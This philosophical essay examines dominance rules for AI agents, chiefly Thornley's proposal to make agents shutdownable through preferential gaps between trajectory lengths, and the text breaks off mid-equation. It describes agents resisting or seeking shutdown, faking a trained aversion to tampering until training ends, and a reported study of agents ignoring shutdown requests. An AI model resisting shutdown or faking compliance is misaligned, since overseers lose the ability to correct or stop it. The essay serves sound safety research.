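# Dominance Rules for AI Agents: What They Permit, Where They Fail and Who Can Exploit Them

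## What it means to restrict an agent only by dominance

A dominance rule forbids an agent to take an option if some alternative does at least as well in every relevant case and better in at least one. It leaves all other choices open. The relevant cases vary by rule. They may be states of the world, such as heads or tails, or, in one rule meant for AI agents, the times at which shutdown could occur. A dominance rule restricts the agent much less than expected utility theory, which is decision theory's standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Under that theory, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total.

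Philosophers and economists mostly treat dominance as a minimum requirement for any sensible theory of choice. Some AI safety researchers now propose building agents around a dominance rule instead of a complete ranking of outcomes, mainly because they hope such agents will not resist shutdown.

### Lotteries, preferences and gaps

An agent that is unsure of the result chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, meaning that it assigns each possible outcome a probability and these add up to one. A sure thing is a lottery with all the probability on a single outcome. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) takes the outcomes for AI agents to be trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions that makes up one possible "life" of the agent.

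Thornley defines "preference" by behavior alone, so saying that a machine has a preference implies nothing about what it feels or judges. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

A lack of preference between two options can be either indifference or a preferential gap, and much of the debate depends on the difference. Indifference is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening of either option would end. Thornley's earlier post *The Shutdown Problem* illustrates it with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Adding a dollar to one envelope would make you prefer it, and removing a dollar from it would make you prefer the other. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that would remain after some improvement or worsening of an option.

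Thornley illustrates a gap with a customer choosing ice cream. The customer sometimes picks pistachio (X) over mint (Y) and sometimes mint over pistachio. The choice between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips (Y+) varies in the same way. But the customer always picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. The customer therefore has no preference between X and Y or between X and Y+, but prefers Y+ to Y.

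Assigning each flavor a single utility number cannot reproduce this pattern. If a higher number means "preferred", the lack of preference between X and Y requires u(X) = u(Y), and the lack of preference between X and Y+ requires u(X) = u(Y+), so u(Y) = u(Y+). But the customer prefers Y+ to Y, which requires u(Y+) > u(Y).

Several numbers per option can represent these preferences. Suppose each flavor has a score for richness and one for freshness: pistachio (5, 2), mint (2, 5), mint choc chip (3, 6). One flavor is preferred to another exactly when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Mint choc chip is then preferred to mint, but neither can be ranked against pistachio. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) describes a long line of work that represents preferences in roughly this way, with vectors or sets of utility functions.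 Lederman's example is a consumer who would happily gain one apple and one orange, but has no preference about whether to give up two oranges for four apples.

Under the Completeness axiom, which rules out gaps, an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Expected utility theory requires this axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, as calling it "very dubious" whether an idealization that includes the postulate is appropriate or even convenient. Lederman cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

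*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) shows that the ice cream trio establishes a gap between X and Y only if we also assume a form of transitivity: if Y+ is preferred to Y, and Y is exactly as good as X, then Y+ is preferred to X. Someone who rejects that premise can hold that the customer is exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint and merely has intransitive preferences. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* starts from Completeness and concludes that transitivity fails. The trio will therefore persuade only people who already trust transitivity more than Completeness.

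This is a fair objection to a claim about what rationality allows, but it has less force against a proposal to build a machine. Under Thornley's definitions, the customer has a gap if the chocolate chips don't settle the choice, whether or not the customer's preferences are transitive. The engineer only needs to know whether a machine can behave that way.

Gaps also differ in size. Thornley's customer would reject the mint if it had raisins in it, so this gap is limited. Thornley wants AI agents to have unlimited gaps between trajectories of different lengths, so that no improvement to one, however large, would make the agent prefer it to the other.

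### Statewise and stochastic dominance

A state of the world is one way the things the agent is unsure about might turn out. One option statewise dominates another if its result is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. To apply this test, the agent compares the two results within each state and doesn't need probabilities.

Stochastic dominance compares chances. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, use a single coin flip on which the two tests give different verdicts:

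| Option | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $4 | $2 |
| Ticket B | $1 | $3 |

Ticket A does not statewise dominate ticket B, because B pays more if the coin lands tails. But A does stochastically dominate B, because A is at least as likely as B to pay at least any given amount, and for some amounts it is more likely. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $1. A is certain to pay at least $2, while B has only a one-in-two chance of doing so. Each has a one-in-two chance of paying at least $3. A has a one-in-two chance of paying at least $4, and B has none.

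An agent that cares only about money has good reason to obey stochastic dominance. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) gives the standard argument, which assumes that only the chances of each payout matter, not the state in which it arrives. If so, the agent loses nothing if we swap B's payouts, so that B pays $3 on heads and $1 on tails. Ticket A then pays more in both states, $4 to $3 on heads and $2 to $1 on tails. Anyone who accepts statewise dominance and agrees that the swap is harmless must therefore accept stochastic dominance too. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory of choice that violates it, even among the main rivals of expected utility theory.

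Both tests rely on the agent being able to compare the outcomes themselves, which is easy with dollars. When the agent can't compare some of the outcomes, the swap is no longer obviously harmless, and philosophers disagree about which principle to give up.

### A full ranking, or a set of survivors

Add a ticket C, which pays $2.90 whatever the coin does. An expected utility maximizer scores every lottery by the sum

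EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where each p is the probability of an outcome and u(o) is that outcome's utility. If utility is simply dollars, A scores 3, C scores 2.9 and B scores 2, so the agent takes A. If utility is the logarithm of dollars, which makes the agent more cautious, C comes out ahead of A, with B still last. Either way the agent has a complete ranking. Two options can tie, but the smallest improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

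An agent that only avoids stochastically dominated options can narrow the choice no further than A and C. It rejects B because A dominates it. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C offers a better chance of at least $2.90 and A offers a better chance of at least $4.

In a single choice between two options, an agent restricted only by stochastic dominance may choose whatever some expected utility maximizer might choose. Tarsney points out that, for a fixed ordering of payoffs, an agent can prefer option A to option B while obeying the expected utility axioms exactly when B does not stochastically dominate A. But the dominance rule does not require coherence across choices, so the agent may be cautious in one decision and reckless in the next, whereas a maximizer has the same attitude to risk in both.

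Restricting an agent only by dominance can permit alarming choices. Suppose that only saving lives matters and that all lives count equally. One option saves 1,000 people with probability 0.5, and the other saves 10 people with probability 0.51. The expected numbers saved are 500 and 5.1. Tarsney notes that stochastic dominance still permits the second option, because it offers a slightly better chance of saving at least ten people. Tarsney also thinks that real agents are uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from their choice, and that enough of this uncertainty, which the example leaves out, brings the requirements of dominance much closer to those of expected value.

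When an agent's preferences don't single out one option, the usual rule is Maximality, which lets the agent choose any option that it does not disprefer to another available option. The economist Amartya Sen has long defended this kind of choice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option is better than. Sen imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after reasoning as carefully as anyone could, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two or call them equally bad. Neither option is then optimal, but both are far better than letting the whole of Iraq be destroyed, and Ashraf can sensibly choose either of them over that.

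Waiting for an optimal option can be a mistake. Sen recalls Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better, even though either would have saved its life.

If an agent's preferences between lotteries come only from dominance, Maximality permits exactly the undominated options. But this version of Maximality only defines what is permitted, so it does not predict what the agent will do. Thornley therefore uses a stronger version, in which the agent never picks an option that it disprefers to an available alternative and chooses at random among the rest.

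### Choosing at random or keeping what one has

Random choice is one of two behaviors that can be read as a lack of preference. The other is sticking with the status quo, where the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers what is on offer. A customer with no preference between pistachio and mint would keep whichever cone they already had. Lederman mentions that some economists use incomplete preferences to explain this behavior. Thornley objects that many choices have no obvious status quo. For example, a customer who has just walked into the shop has no cone to keep.

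The choice of reading affects how the agent behaves. An agent that swaps at random can drift, one permitted trade at a time, from mint choc chip to pistachio and then to plain mint, while an agent that keeps what it has refuses the first swap. Much of the dispute over whether preferential gaps are dangerous depends on which agent people have in mind.

Observers can also easily misread random choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who compare pairs of answers to provide training data for language models. These people usually have to pick one answer, even when they find the two incomparable. Their picks may vary from day to day, and a system that assumes complete preferences will then treat them as irrational. Anyone studying an AI agent faces the same problem, because varying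 choices might reflect indifference, a gap in the agent's preferences or an error. Telling indifference from a gap requires improving one option slightly and seeing whether the agent then chooses it consistently.

### Why anyone would want such an agent

Agents with many different goals have a reason to avoid shutdown, because they achieve nothing once they are off. Complete preferences make this hard to fix. If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long run, improving the long run by one dollar gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and improving the short run gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The agent is safe only when the two runs are exactly tied, which is rare. An agent with a preferential gap between the runs would still prefer neither after the extra dollar. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents that have gaps between all trajectories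 of different lengths, and that follow a dominance rule which stops them from giving anything up to change when shutdown happens. The proposal is a fallback in case developers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences. Choosing at random between short and long runs is a much simpler pattern, and Thornley expects it to be easier to train.

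*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes that the problem is this hard. It argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between a history in which it tries to dodge an order and one in which it does not, so the theorems behind the worry need not apply to it. The paper allows that the worry returns for agents badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley has those agents in mind, so the disagreement is largely about how likely developers are to produce them. Benavoli and colleagues also want AI systems that can handle incomplete preferences, but their reason is that the people the systems serve have such preferences. To solve the shutdown problem, they would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

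Whether a dominance rule is a safe basis for an agent depends on how it does on three tests. The first is whether others can exploit the agent through trades. The rule may permit each trade in a series even though the series as a whole leaves the agent worse off, which philosophers call a money pump. An agent that foresees this might also protect itself by filling in the gaps in its preferences, which would remove the feature it was built to have. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, even by its own standards, if it commits itself to more complete ones.

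The second test is error in the objective. An agent judges dominance by its own preferences and beliefs. The rule is attractive because it makes choices consistent, so an agent that mixes up the payouts of tickets A and B will reject the better ticket every time. An agent that values the wrong thing will likewise discard options its users would have wanted.

The third test is whether other agents are present. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on which ticket anyone holds, but the actions of a trading partner or an attacker may. Someone who knows that an agent refuses only dominated options can choose which options to offer it, and can add or remove an alternative to change which ones the rule permits.

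## Timestep Dominance and the argument that it prevents resistance to shutdown

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that did nothing would leave the button alone, so the difficulty is designing one that leaves it alone and is also competent.

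### A balance that any small change destroys

Thornley states the difficulty precisely in a journal paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, which shares its main title with the 2024 post that proposes a remedy. In the paper's setup, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, which might be 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent a press, and that one that prefers being off will reliably try to cause one. The proof relies mainly on the premise that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y. It also assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences,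 and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

Such an agent does not interfere with the button only if it has no preference between staying on and shutting down, and complete preferences make that rare. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which gives six possible trajectories of each length. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, since no two long ones are equally good. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. In each of those six, one extra fact in either trajectory would break the tie.

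An agent that prefers the short trajectory is also a problem, because it can misbehave on purpose to get itself shut down, as Thornley notes in the post *The Shutdown Problem*.

Thornley's third theorem gives reason to doubt that the time and energy needed to tamper with a button would deter an agent with only a mild preference. A trajectory can be written as a list of the number of facts discovered at each timestep, ending in shutdown. An agent with any patience will sometimes accept less now for more later, so suppose that it prefers ⟨4, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 2, shutdown⟩, and ⟨5, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, where shutdown comes one step sooner. By transitivity it prefers ⟨4, 5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it would give up a fact at the first timestep to delay shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. Useful agents need patience, so the small amount of time and energy that tampering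 takes will mostly deter agents too impatient to be useful.

Developers could instead train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley thinks this is worth trying but doesn't want to rely on it. Trainers might fail to notice some kinds of tampering and so reward them. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that lowered its reward in training, and then find new ones. An agent that already has another goal might fake the dislike until training ends.

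In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects that the first of these theorems describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. An agent that receives an urgent request learns that staying on may well lead to disaster, and if it cares about disasters, it may then want to shut down too. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to.

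The argument barely applies to an agent that wants only paperclips, because human alarm is no evidence that there will be fewer paperclips. Current systems also sometimes continue after a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts such requests into recorded runs of AI agents and lists prioritizing the task as one of the reasons agents gave for not complying.

### Gaps between trajectories of different lengths

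Thornley's remedy is to give up Completeness. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST still ranks the six short trajectories against each other, and likewise the six long ones, but it has no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

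Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a trajectory's length depends only on when that signal arrives. Breaking down without receiving the signal does not shorten the trajectory, so an agent can still act to avoid damage. Thornley imagines a robot that collects trash and is certain to receive the signal at timestep 5. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of being wrecked and earning nothing. Otherwise it earns 1 unit of utility at each of four timesteps, so its expected total is 2. If it waits for a gap in the traffic, it loses the first unit but is certain to earn the other 3. Both options have the same length, so the robot compares their expected utilities and waits.

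POST is the part of the proposal that developers have to train into the agent. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward function that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary its choice. But POST covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, and a deployed agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so it also needs a rule for choosing between lotteries.

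### Timestep Dominance, later called Neutrality

The 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem* uses a rule called Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected total utility, conditional on shutdown at a given timestep, is at least as high for every timestep and higher for at least one. The agent must prefer the dominating lottery. To apply the rule, the agent groups each lottery's possible outcomes by when shutdown occurs, then compares the lotteries within each group. The probability of each group doesn't affect the comparison.

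Thornley illustrates the rule with an agent that has ended up caring only about paperclips and realizes that people want to shut it down. It can allow this or resist. If it resists, it loses one paperclip at the first timestep but is much more likely to run for longer.

| Option | Shorter run | Longer run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
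| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Resisting moves 0.8 of the probability from the shorter run to the longer one, which produces two more paperclips, so the expected gain is 1.6. Resisting also produces one fewer paperclip whichever run occurs, which leaves a net gain of 0.6.

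An agent that follows Timestep Dominance compares its options at each possible run length and ignores the fact that resisting makes a long run more likely. If the run is short, Allow gives 1 paperclip and Resist gives 0. If it is long, Allow gives 3 and Resist gives 2. Allow is better in both cases, so the agent allows shutdown. If the second timestep were worth two million paperclips under either option, a maximizer would have a strong reason to resist, but this agent would still allow shutdown because Allow would still give one more paperclip at each length.

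*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which Thornley last revised in July 2026, uses a similar condition called Neutrality. Roughly, it requires that the agent never give anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. Neutrality is slightly more general because it works with whatever preferences the agent has among lotteries of a given length, while Timestep Dominance compares utility summed over timesteps. Neutrality also applies only when both options leave the same lengths possible.

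The bigger change is in where the rule comes from. In 2024 Thornley proposed training agents to obey it directly, by giving them less reward for choosing timestep-dominated lotteries, and expected POST to make that training easier. In the later paper Thornley derives the rule from POST together with assumptions about competent agents. If the derivation works, developers need to train in little besides POST. It needs these premises:

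| Premise | What it requires | Where it is meant to come from |
|---|---|---|
| POST | No preference between trajectories of different lengths | Training |
| POSL | No preference between lotteries unless they leave exactly the same lengths possible | Training, or a proof from POST and three conditions expected of competent agents |
| ILPACS | No paying to shift probability between options the agent has no preference between | Expected of competent agents |
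| Maximality | No choosing an option that the agent disprefers to another available one | Expected of competent agents |
| Shared lengths | Allowing and resisting leave the same lengths possible | Expected of competent agents |
| ReSIC | Resisting shutdown always costs the agent something it wants | An empirical bet about the agent's goals and circumstances |

### From trajectories to lotteries

POSL stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries. Two lotteries are same-length if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 0.6 chance of length 1 and a 0.4 chance of length 2 is same-length with one that has chances of 0.9 and 0.1, so an agent that satisfies POSL can prefer one to the other. The agent cannot have a preference between the first lottery and one that is certain to have length 1,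 because their possible lengths overlap only partly, or between the first lottery and one over lengths 3 and 4, because their possible lengths do not overlap at all.

Thornley thinks that developers could train POSL directly, in the same way as POST, but also offers a proof of POSL from POST. For lotteries that share no lengths, the proof uses Negative Dominance, a principle that Lederman also discusses. It requires an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y to prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. POST rules out any such preference between outcomes of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

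Partly overlapping lotteries are harder. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user must choose between a certain $3 in a short run and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 in a short run and a one-third chance of $5 in a long run. The certain $3 looks better because it pays more whenever the lengths match, and the agent has no preference when they differ. Thornley shows that preferences of this kind form a cycle. The table lists six options and what each pays in three equally likely states of the world.

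| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option beats the next by a dollar in two of the three states, and in the remaining state the lengths differ. An agent that follows this pattern therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and so on to F. But F beats A in the same way, so the agent also prefers F to A. Thornley assumes that a competent agent's preferences don't form a cycle like this. He also assumes Non-Arbitrariness, which roughly means that an agent with any preference between partly overlapping lotteries will have all the preferences that fit this pattern closely enough. Since those preferences form a cycle, a competent agent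 must have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

Non-Arbitrariness is a demanding condition for a neural network to meet. A trained system could easily have scattered preferences of this kind, but too few to form a cycle. But the proof of Neutrality doesn't use this half of POSL. It requires only that the agent have no preferences between lotteries that share no lengths, which follows from POST and Negative Dominance.

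### Not paying to change the odds

The next premise is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, or ILPACS. Thornley introduces it with an ice cream shop that offers you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavor. The flavors are vanilla, chocolate, strawberry, mint and pistachio, and you have no preference between any of them. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards a flavor you choose, though no flavor's chance can fall to zero. You would refuse. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when a particular flavor came up, or if the server made one flavor blander instead of charging you.

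More exactly, suppose that lottery X is a mixture of several parts, and that the agent has no preference between any two of these parts. Lottery Y has a matching part for each part of X, but may mix them in different proportions. If none of Y's parts is better than its match in X and at least one is worse, an agent that satisfies ILPACS prefers X to Y.

Neutrality follows from POSL and ILPACS. Two same-length lotteries, such as Allow and Resist, can each be split into parts by trajectory-length. POSL implies that the agent has no preference between the short and long parts of Allow. Each part of Resist is worse than the matching part of Allow. ILPACS then implies that the agent prefers Allow, whatever the proportions of the parts.

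Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy ILPACS. First, violating it looks incoherent. Suppose that on Mondays customers can choose a flavor or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays they have to spin but can bribe the server. Someone who happily spins on Monday and pays the bribe on Tuesday seems not to know whether they care about the flavor. Second, ordinary training discourages violations. A coffee-fetching robot may pick at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. But if it bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, and its trainers will give it less reward.

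The coffee argument is weaker when applied to shutdown. The robot picks at random because its user doesn't care which cup arrives, so paying to change the odds is a mistake. With trajectory-lengths, developers impose the random choice for safety, and the user may well care about the result. A user who wants more money in the bank would often be glad if the agent spent a dollar to keep working for another hour. Training for usefulness could then reward the payments that ILPACS forbids, unless developers prevent this. So whether a habit of choosing at random leads to a refusal to pay is partly an empirical question. The early evidence is encouraging. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that, in tests unlike their training, agents trained for POST were significantly less likely to pay to influence when shutdown happened.

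### From a preference to a refusal to resist

Neutrality settles choices between two options, but a real agent usually has many. Under Maximality, an agent that would always choose Allow over Resist when offered only those two never chooses Resist from a larger menu that includes Allow. Maximality doesn't follow from the behavioral definition of preference, which covers only choices between pairs. An agent whose ranking of two options changed when a third was added could satisfy Neutrality and still resist.

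The last premise, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), is that for every available way of resisting, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that leaves the same lengths possible and that the agent considers at least as good at every length and better at some length. Thornley argues that this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could nearly always use for what it wants instead. Similar reasoning suggests that the agent won't seek shutdown either.

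The argument works even if the agent would lose very few paperclips by resisting shutdown, because a neutral agent doesn't weigh that loss against what it could do with a longer run. A patient agent with complete preferences does, and usually finds the longer run worth more. But the loss can't be zero. If it were, Allow and Resist would be equally good at each length, and Neutrality would give the agent no reason to choose Allow. If the agent then had no preference between them, it would choose at random under Maximality, and would sometimes resist.

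An agent with idle capacity might be in this position. If it is waiting for a reply and has nothing better to do, it loses nothing by spending those few seconds on resistance. Thornley answers that people can add disadvantages to resisting. They can make resistance use up resources, announce that they will stop trading with agents that resist, or train in an aversion to resisting. If that aversion were the only safeguard, it would have to outweigh everything else the agent wants. For a neutral agent, even a "weak and patchy" aversion helps, because wherever it applies it supplies the small disadvantage that the argument needs.

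The claim has become more modest over time. The 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem* hypothesized that some way of not resisting shutdown timestep-dominates every way of resisting "in all cases", with a caveat in a footnote. In the later paper, the claim is limited to almost all situations. The exceptions discussed there include agents that treat a long run as evidence of their own power and agents that block the shutdown button by accident.

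### Whether the agent must think every length possible

An agent that satisfies POST chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that this wouldn't make a capable agent resist shutdown some of the time, because such an agent can't be certain when shutdown will come and so never chooses between trajectories of known length. Resisting might make early shutdown 1% likely and allowing it might make early shutdown 99% likely, but both lengths remain possible either way. The options are therefore same-length lotteries, and Neutrality applies.

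Thornley argues that an agent would not be competent if it gave some trajectory length a probability of zero. If the agent revises its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, it multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so zero stays zero. No evidence, however strong, could then convince it that its trajectory would have that length. It might also accept a bet that would cost it everything it has at that length and pay nothing otherwise.

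As an account of ideal reasoning, this is fairly convincing. The usual objection to giving every possibility some probability concerns continuous quantities, such as the exact landing point of a dart, where there are too many possibilities for each to have a positive probability. Timesteps are discrete, so an agent could give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent also doesn't have to consider every trajectory length possible, as long as the same lengths are possible under each of its options.

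I find the argument less convincing as a prediction about trained systems, which may round very small probabilities down to zero. Suppose the paperclip agent is certain that allowing shutdown will lead to shutdown, so Allow gives one paperclip in a short run. Resist could still lead to a short or a long run. The two lotteries now only partly overlap, so POSL implies that the agent has no preference between them. It therefore chooses at random and sometimes resists. If it had left a one-in-a-billion chance of a longer run under Allow, with the same three paperclips as before, it would always have allowed shutdown. Thornley wanted to avoid a balance that any tiny change destroys, but here a tiny difference in belief again decides what the agent does.

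Ordinary training may not remove such rounding. Few tasks involve risking everything on a one-in-a-billion event, so an agent that rounds could do well at nearly everything its trainers measure. Developers would have to test for the problem directly, for example by telling an agent that shutdown is certain unless it acts and checking whether it ever gives anything up to prevent shutdown.

If deployed agents only choose between same-length lotteries, as Thornley claims, they never face the choices that POST and POSL leave open. Thornley accepts this consequence and says the gaps play a vital but indirect role. Developers create them by training the agent on choices between trajectories of different lengths, and the gaps later lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of those lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* gives the same reason for training on trajectories when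 the real world offers lotteries. So the proposal depends on a habit formed in one kind of choice carrying over to another, which makes ILPACS the premise most in need of testing.

### Why the agent's goal is not supposed to matter

The argument does not require the agent to want what its developers intended. The paperclip agent is misaligned by stipulation, and it still allows shutdown. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants facts or dollars, because the argument relies only on the fact that resisting leaves the agent with less of what it wants at each trajectory length.

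In practice, the only kind of preference Thornley excludes is valuing acts of resistance for their own sake. An agent that enjoyed disabling its off switch would do better at every trajectory length by disabling it, so ReSIC would be false. Otherwise the agent can have almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length. This is partly why Thornley expects POST to be easier to train than full alignment.

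If the agent satisfies POST and the other premises hold, developers also don't have to get its preferences between trajectories of the same length right the first time. They can shut it down, change those preferences, and try again as often as they need to. This would address a common worry in AI safety that a badly misaligned agent won't allow a second attempt.

The goal can still matter through ReSIC. For example, an agent might run in the data center that it is supposed to keep online. The work that keeps the servers on may also keep the agent on, so avoiding shutdown takes no effort away from its task. Allowing shutdown would then free no effort that it could put to better use. Developers relying on the argument would need to check, for each job they give an agent, that resisting shutdown is a separate activity from doing the job well.

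## Dominance reasoning when an act changes the odds

Timestep Dominance compares options at each possible run length and ignores how each option changes the chances of those lengths. Decision theorists have long warned against such comparisons. In an example that Thornley takes from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. You should pay because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, even though, for either condition of the windshield when you return, you would be $10 better off if you hadn't paid.

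Suppose a new windshield costs $400, and the chance of finding yours smashed is 0.05 if you pay the $10 and 0.5 if you don't. Paying then costs $10 + 0.05 × $400 = $30 on average, and not paying costs 0.5 × $400 = $200. The case-by-case comparison leaves out this difference because it treats the chance of a smashed windshield as fixed, when your choice changes it.

In a section of *The Logic of Decision* (first published in 1965) titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", Richard Jeffrey discusses the argument that a country should give up its nuclear weapons because it is better off without them whether war comes or peace holds. The argument works only if war is equally likely whether or not the country disarms, but deterrence is meant to make war less likely. Someone who favors disarmament could repair the argument by claiming that an arsenal adds enough risk of accidental war to cancel out the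 benefit of deterrence, but that claim about probabilities needs its own evidence.

One classic version of expected utility theory makes the fallacy easy to commit. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, describes the version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, which values an act A by the sum

EU(A) = cr(S₁)u(A & S₁) + cr(S₂)u(A & S₂) + … + cr(Sₙ)u(A & Sₙ),

where each S is a state of the world and cr(S) is the agent's confidence that the world is in that state. These weights are the same for every act, so an act with a better result in every state always has a higher total. If you give a smashed windshield a single probability p, paying costs 10 + 400p and not paying costs 400p, so not paying wins whatever p is. Jeffrey's theory instead weights each result by the agent's confidence in the state *given* the act, which produces the figures of $30 and $200.

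### How the verdict depends on the choice of states

Savage's formula also gives the right answer about the windshield if you instead divide up the possibilities by how the shady character is disposed to behave, as the table does. Your payment doesn't affect that disposition.

| The shady character | Probability | Pay | Don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashes the windshield either way | 0.05 | −$410 | −$400 |
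| Smashes it only if you don't pay | 0.45 | −$10 | −$400 |
| Leaves it alone either way | 0.50 | −$10 | $0 |

Not paying is better in the first and third rows but $390 worse in the second, so neither option dominates. Only the list of states has changed, and the averages are still −$30 and −$200.

Robert Nozick made the choice of states a central problem for philosophers in 1969, when he published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) describes a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

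If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes dominates because it is $1,000 better in each. Neither choice dominates if the states are instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". When the prediction is right, taking only the opaque box gives $1 million and taking both gives $1,000. When it is wrong, taking only the opaque box gives nothing and taking both gives $1,001,000. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under Jeffrey's method is $990,000 for the opaque box alone and $11,000 for both boxes.

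Newcomb's problem differs from the windshield case because your choice is only evidence about what the predictor has already done and cannot change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theory counts causal dependence rather than merely evidential dependence, so its supporters usually take both boxes. Nozick objected both to using dominance without restriction and to using Jeffrey's conditional probabilities everywhere. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, reports that examples like Newcomb's convinced Jeffrey that his original theory did not always pick the right act. Skyrms adds that Savage's theory picks the right act if the acts have no causal influence on the states.

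The Newcomb debate doesn't help to defend Timestep Dominance. Disabling the shutdown button causally raises the chance of a longer run, just as paying the shady character causally raises the chance of an intact windshield. Both sides of the debate would therefore refuse to treat run lengths as fixed states for an agent that cared how long it ran.

### Whether Timestep Dominance makes the driver's mistake

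Thornley's defense is that the agent doesn't care how long it runs. The driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. By contrast, under POST the paperclip agent has no preference between getting two paperclips in a long run and getting one in a short run, because the runs differ in length. Resisting shutdown might lead to the first outcome, and allowing it might lead to the second.

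Some arithmetic shows why this matters. The difference in expected utility between Resist (R) and Allow (A) splits into two parts:

EU(R) − EU(A) = Σ p_R(l)[u_l(R) − u_l(A)] + Σ [p_R(l) − p_A(l)]u_l(A),

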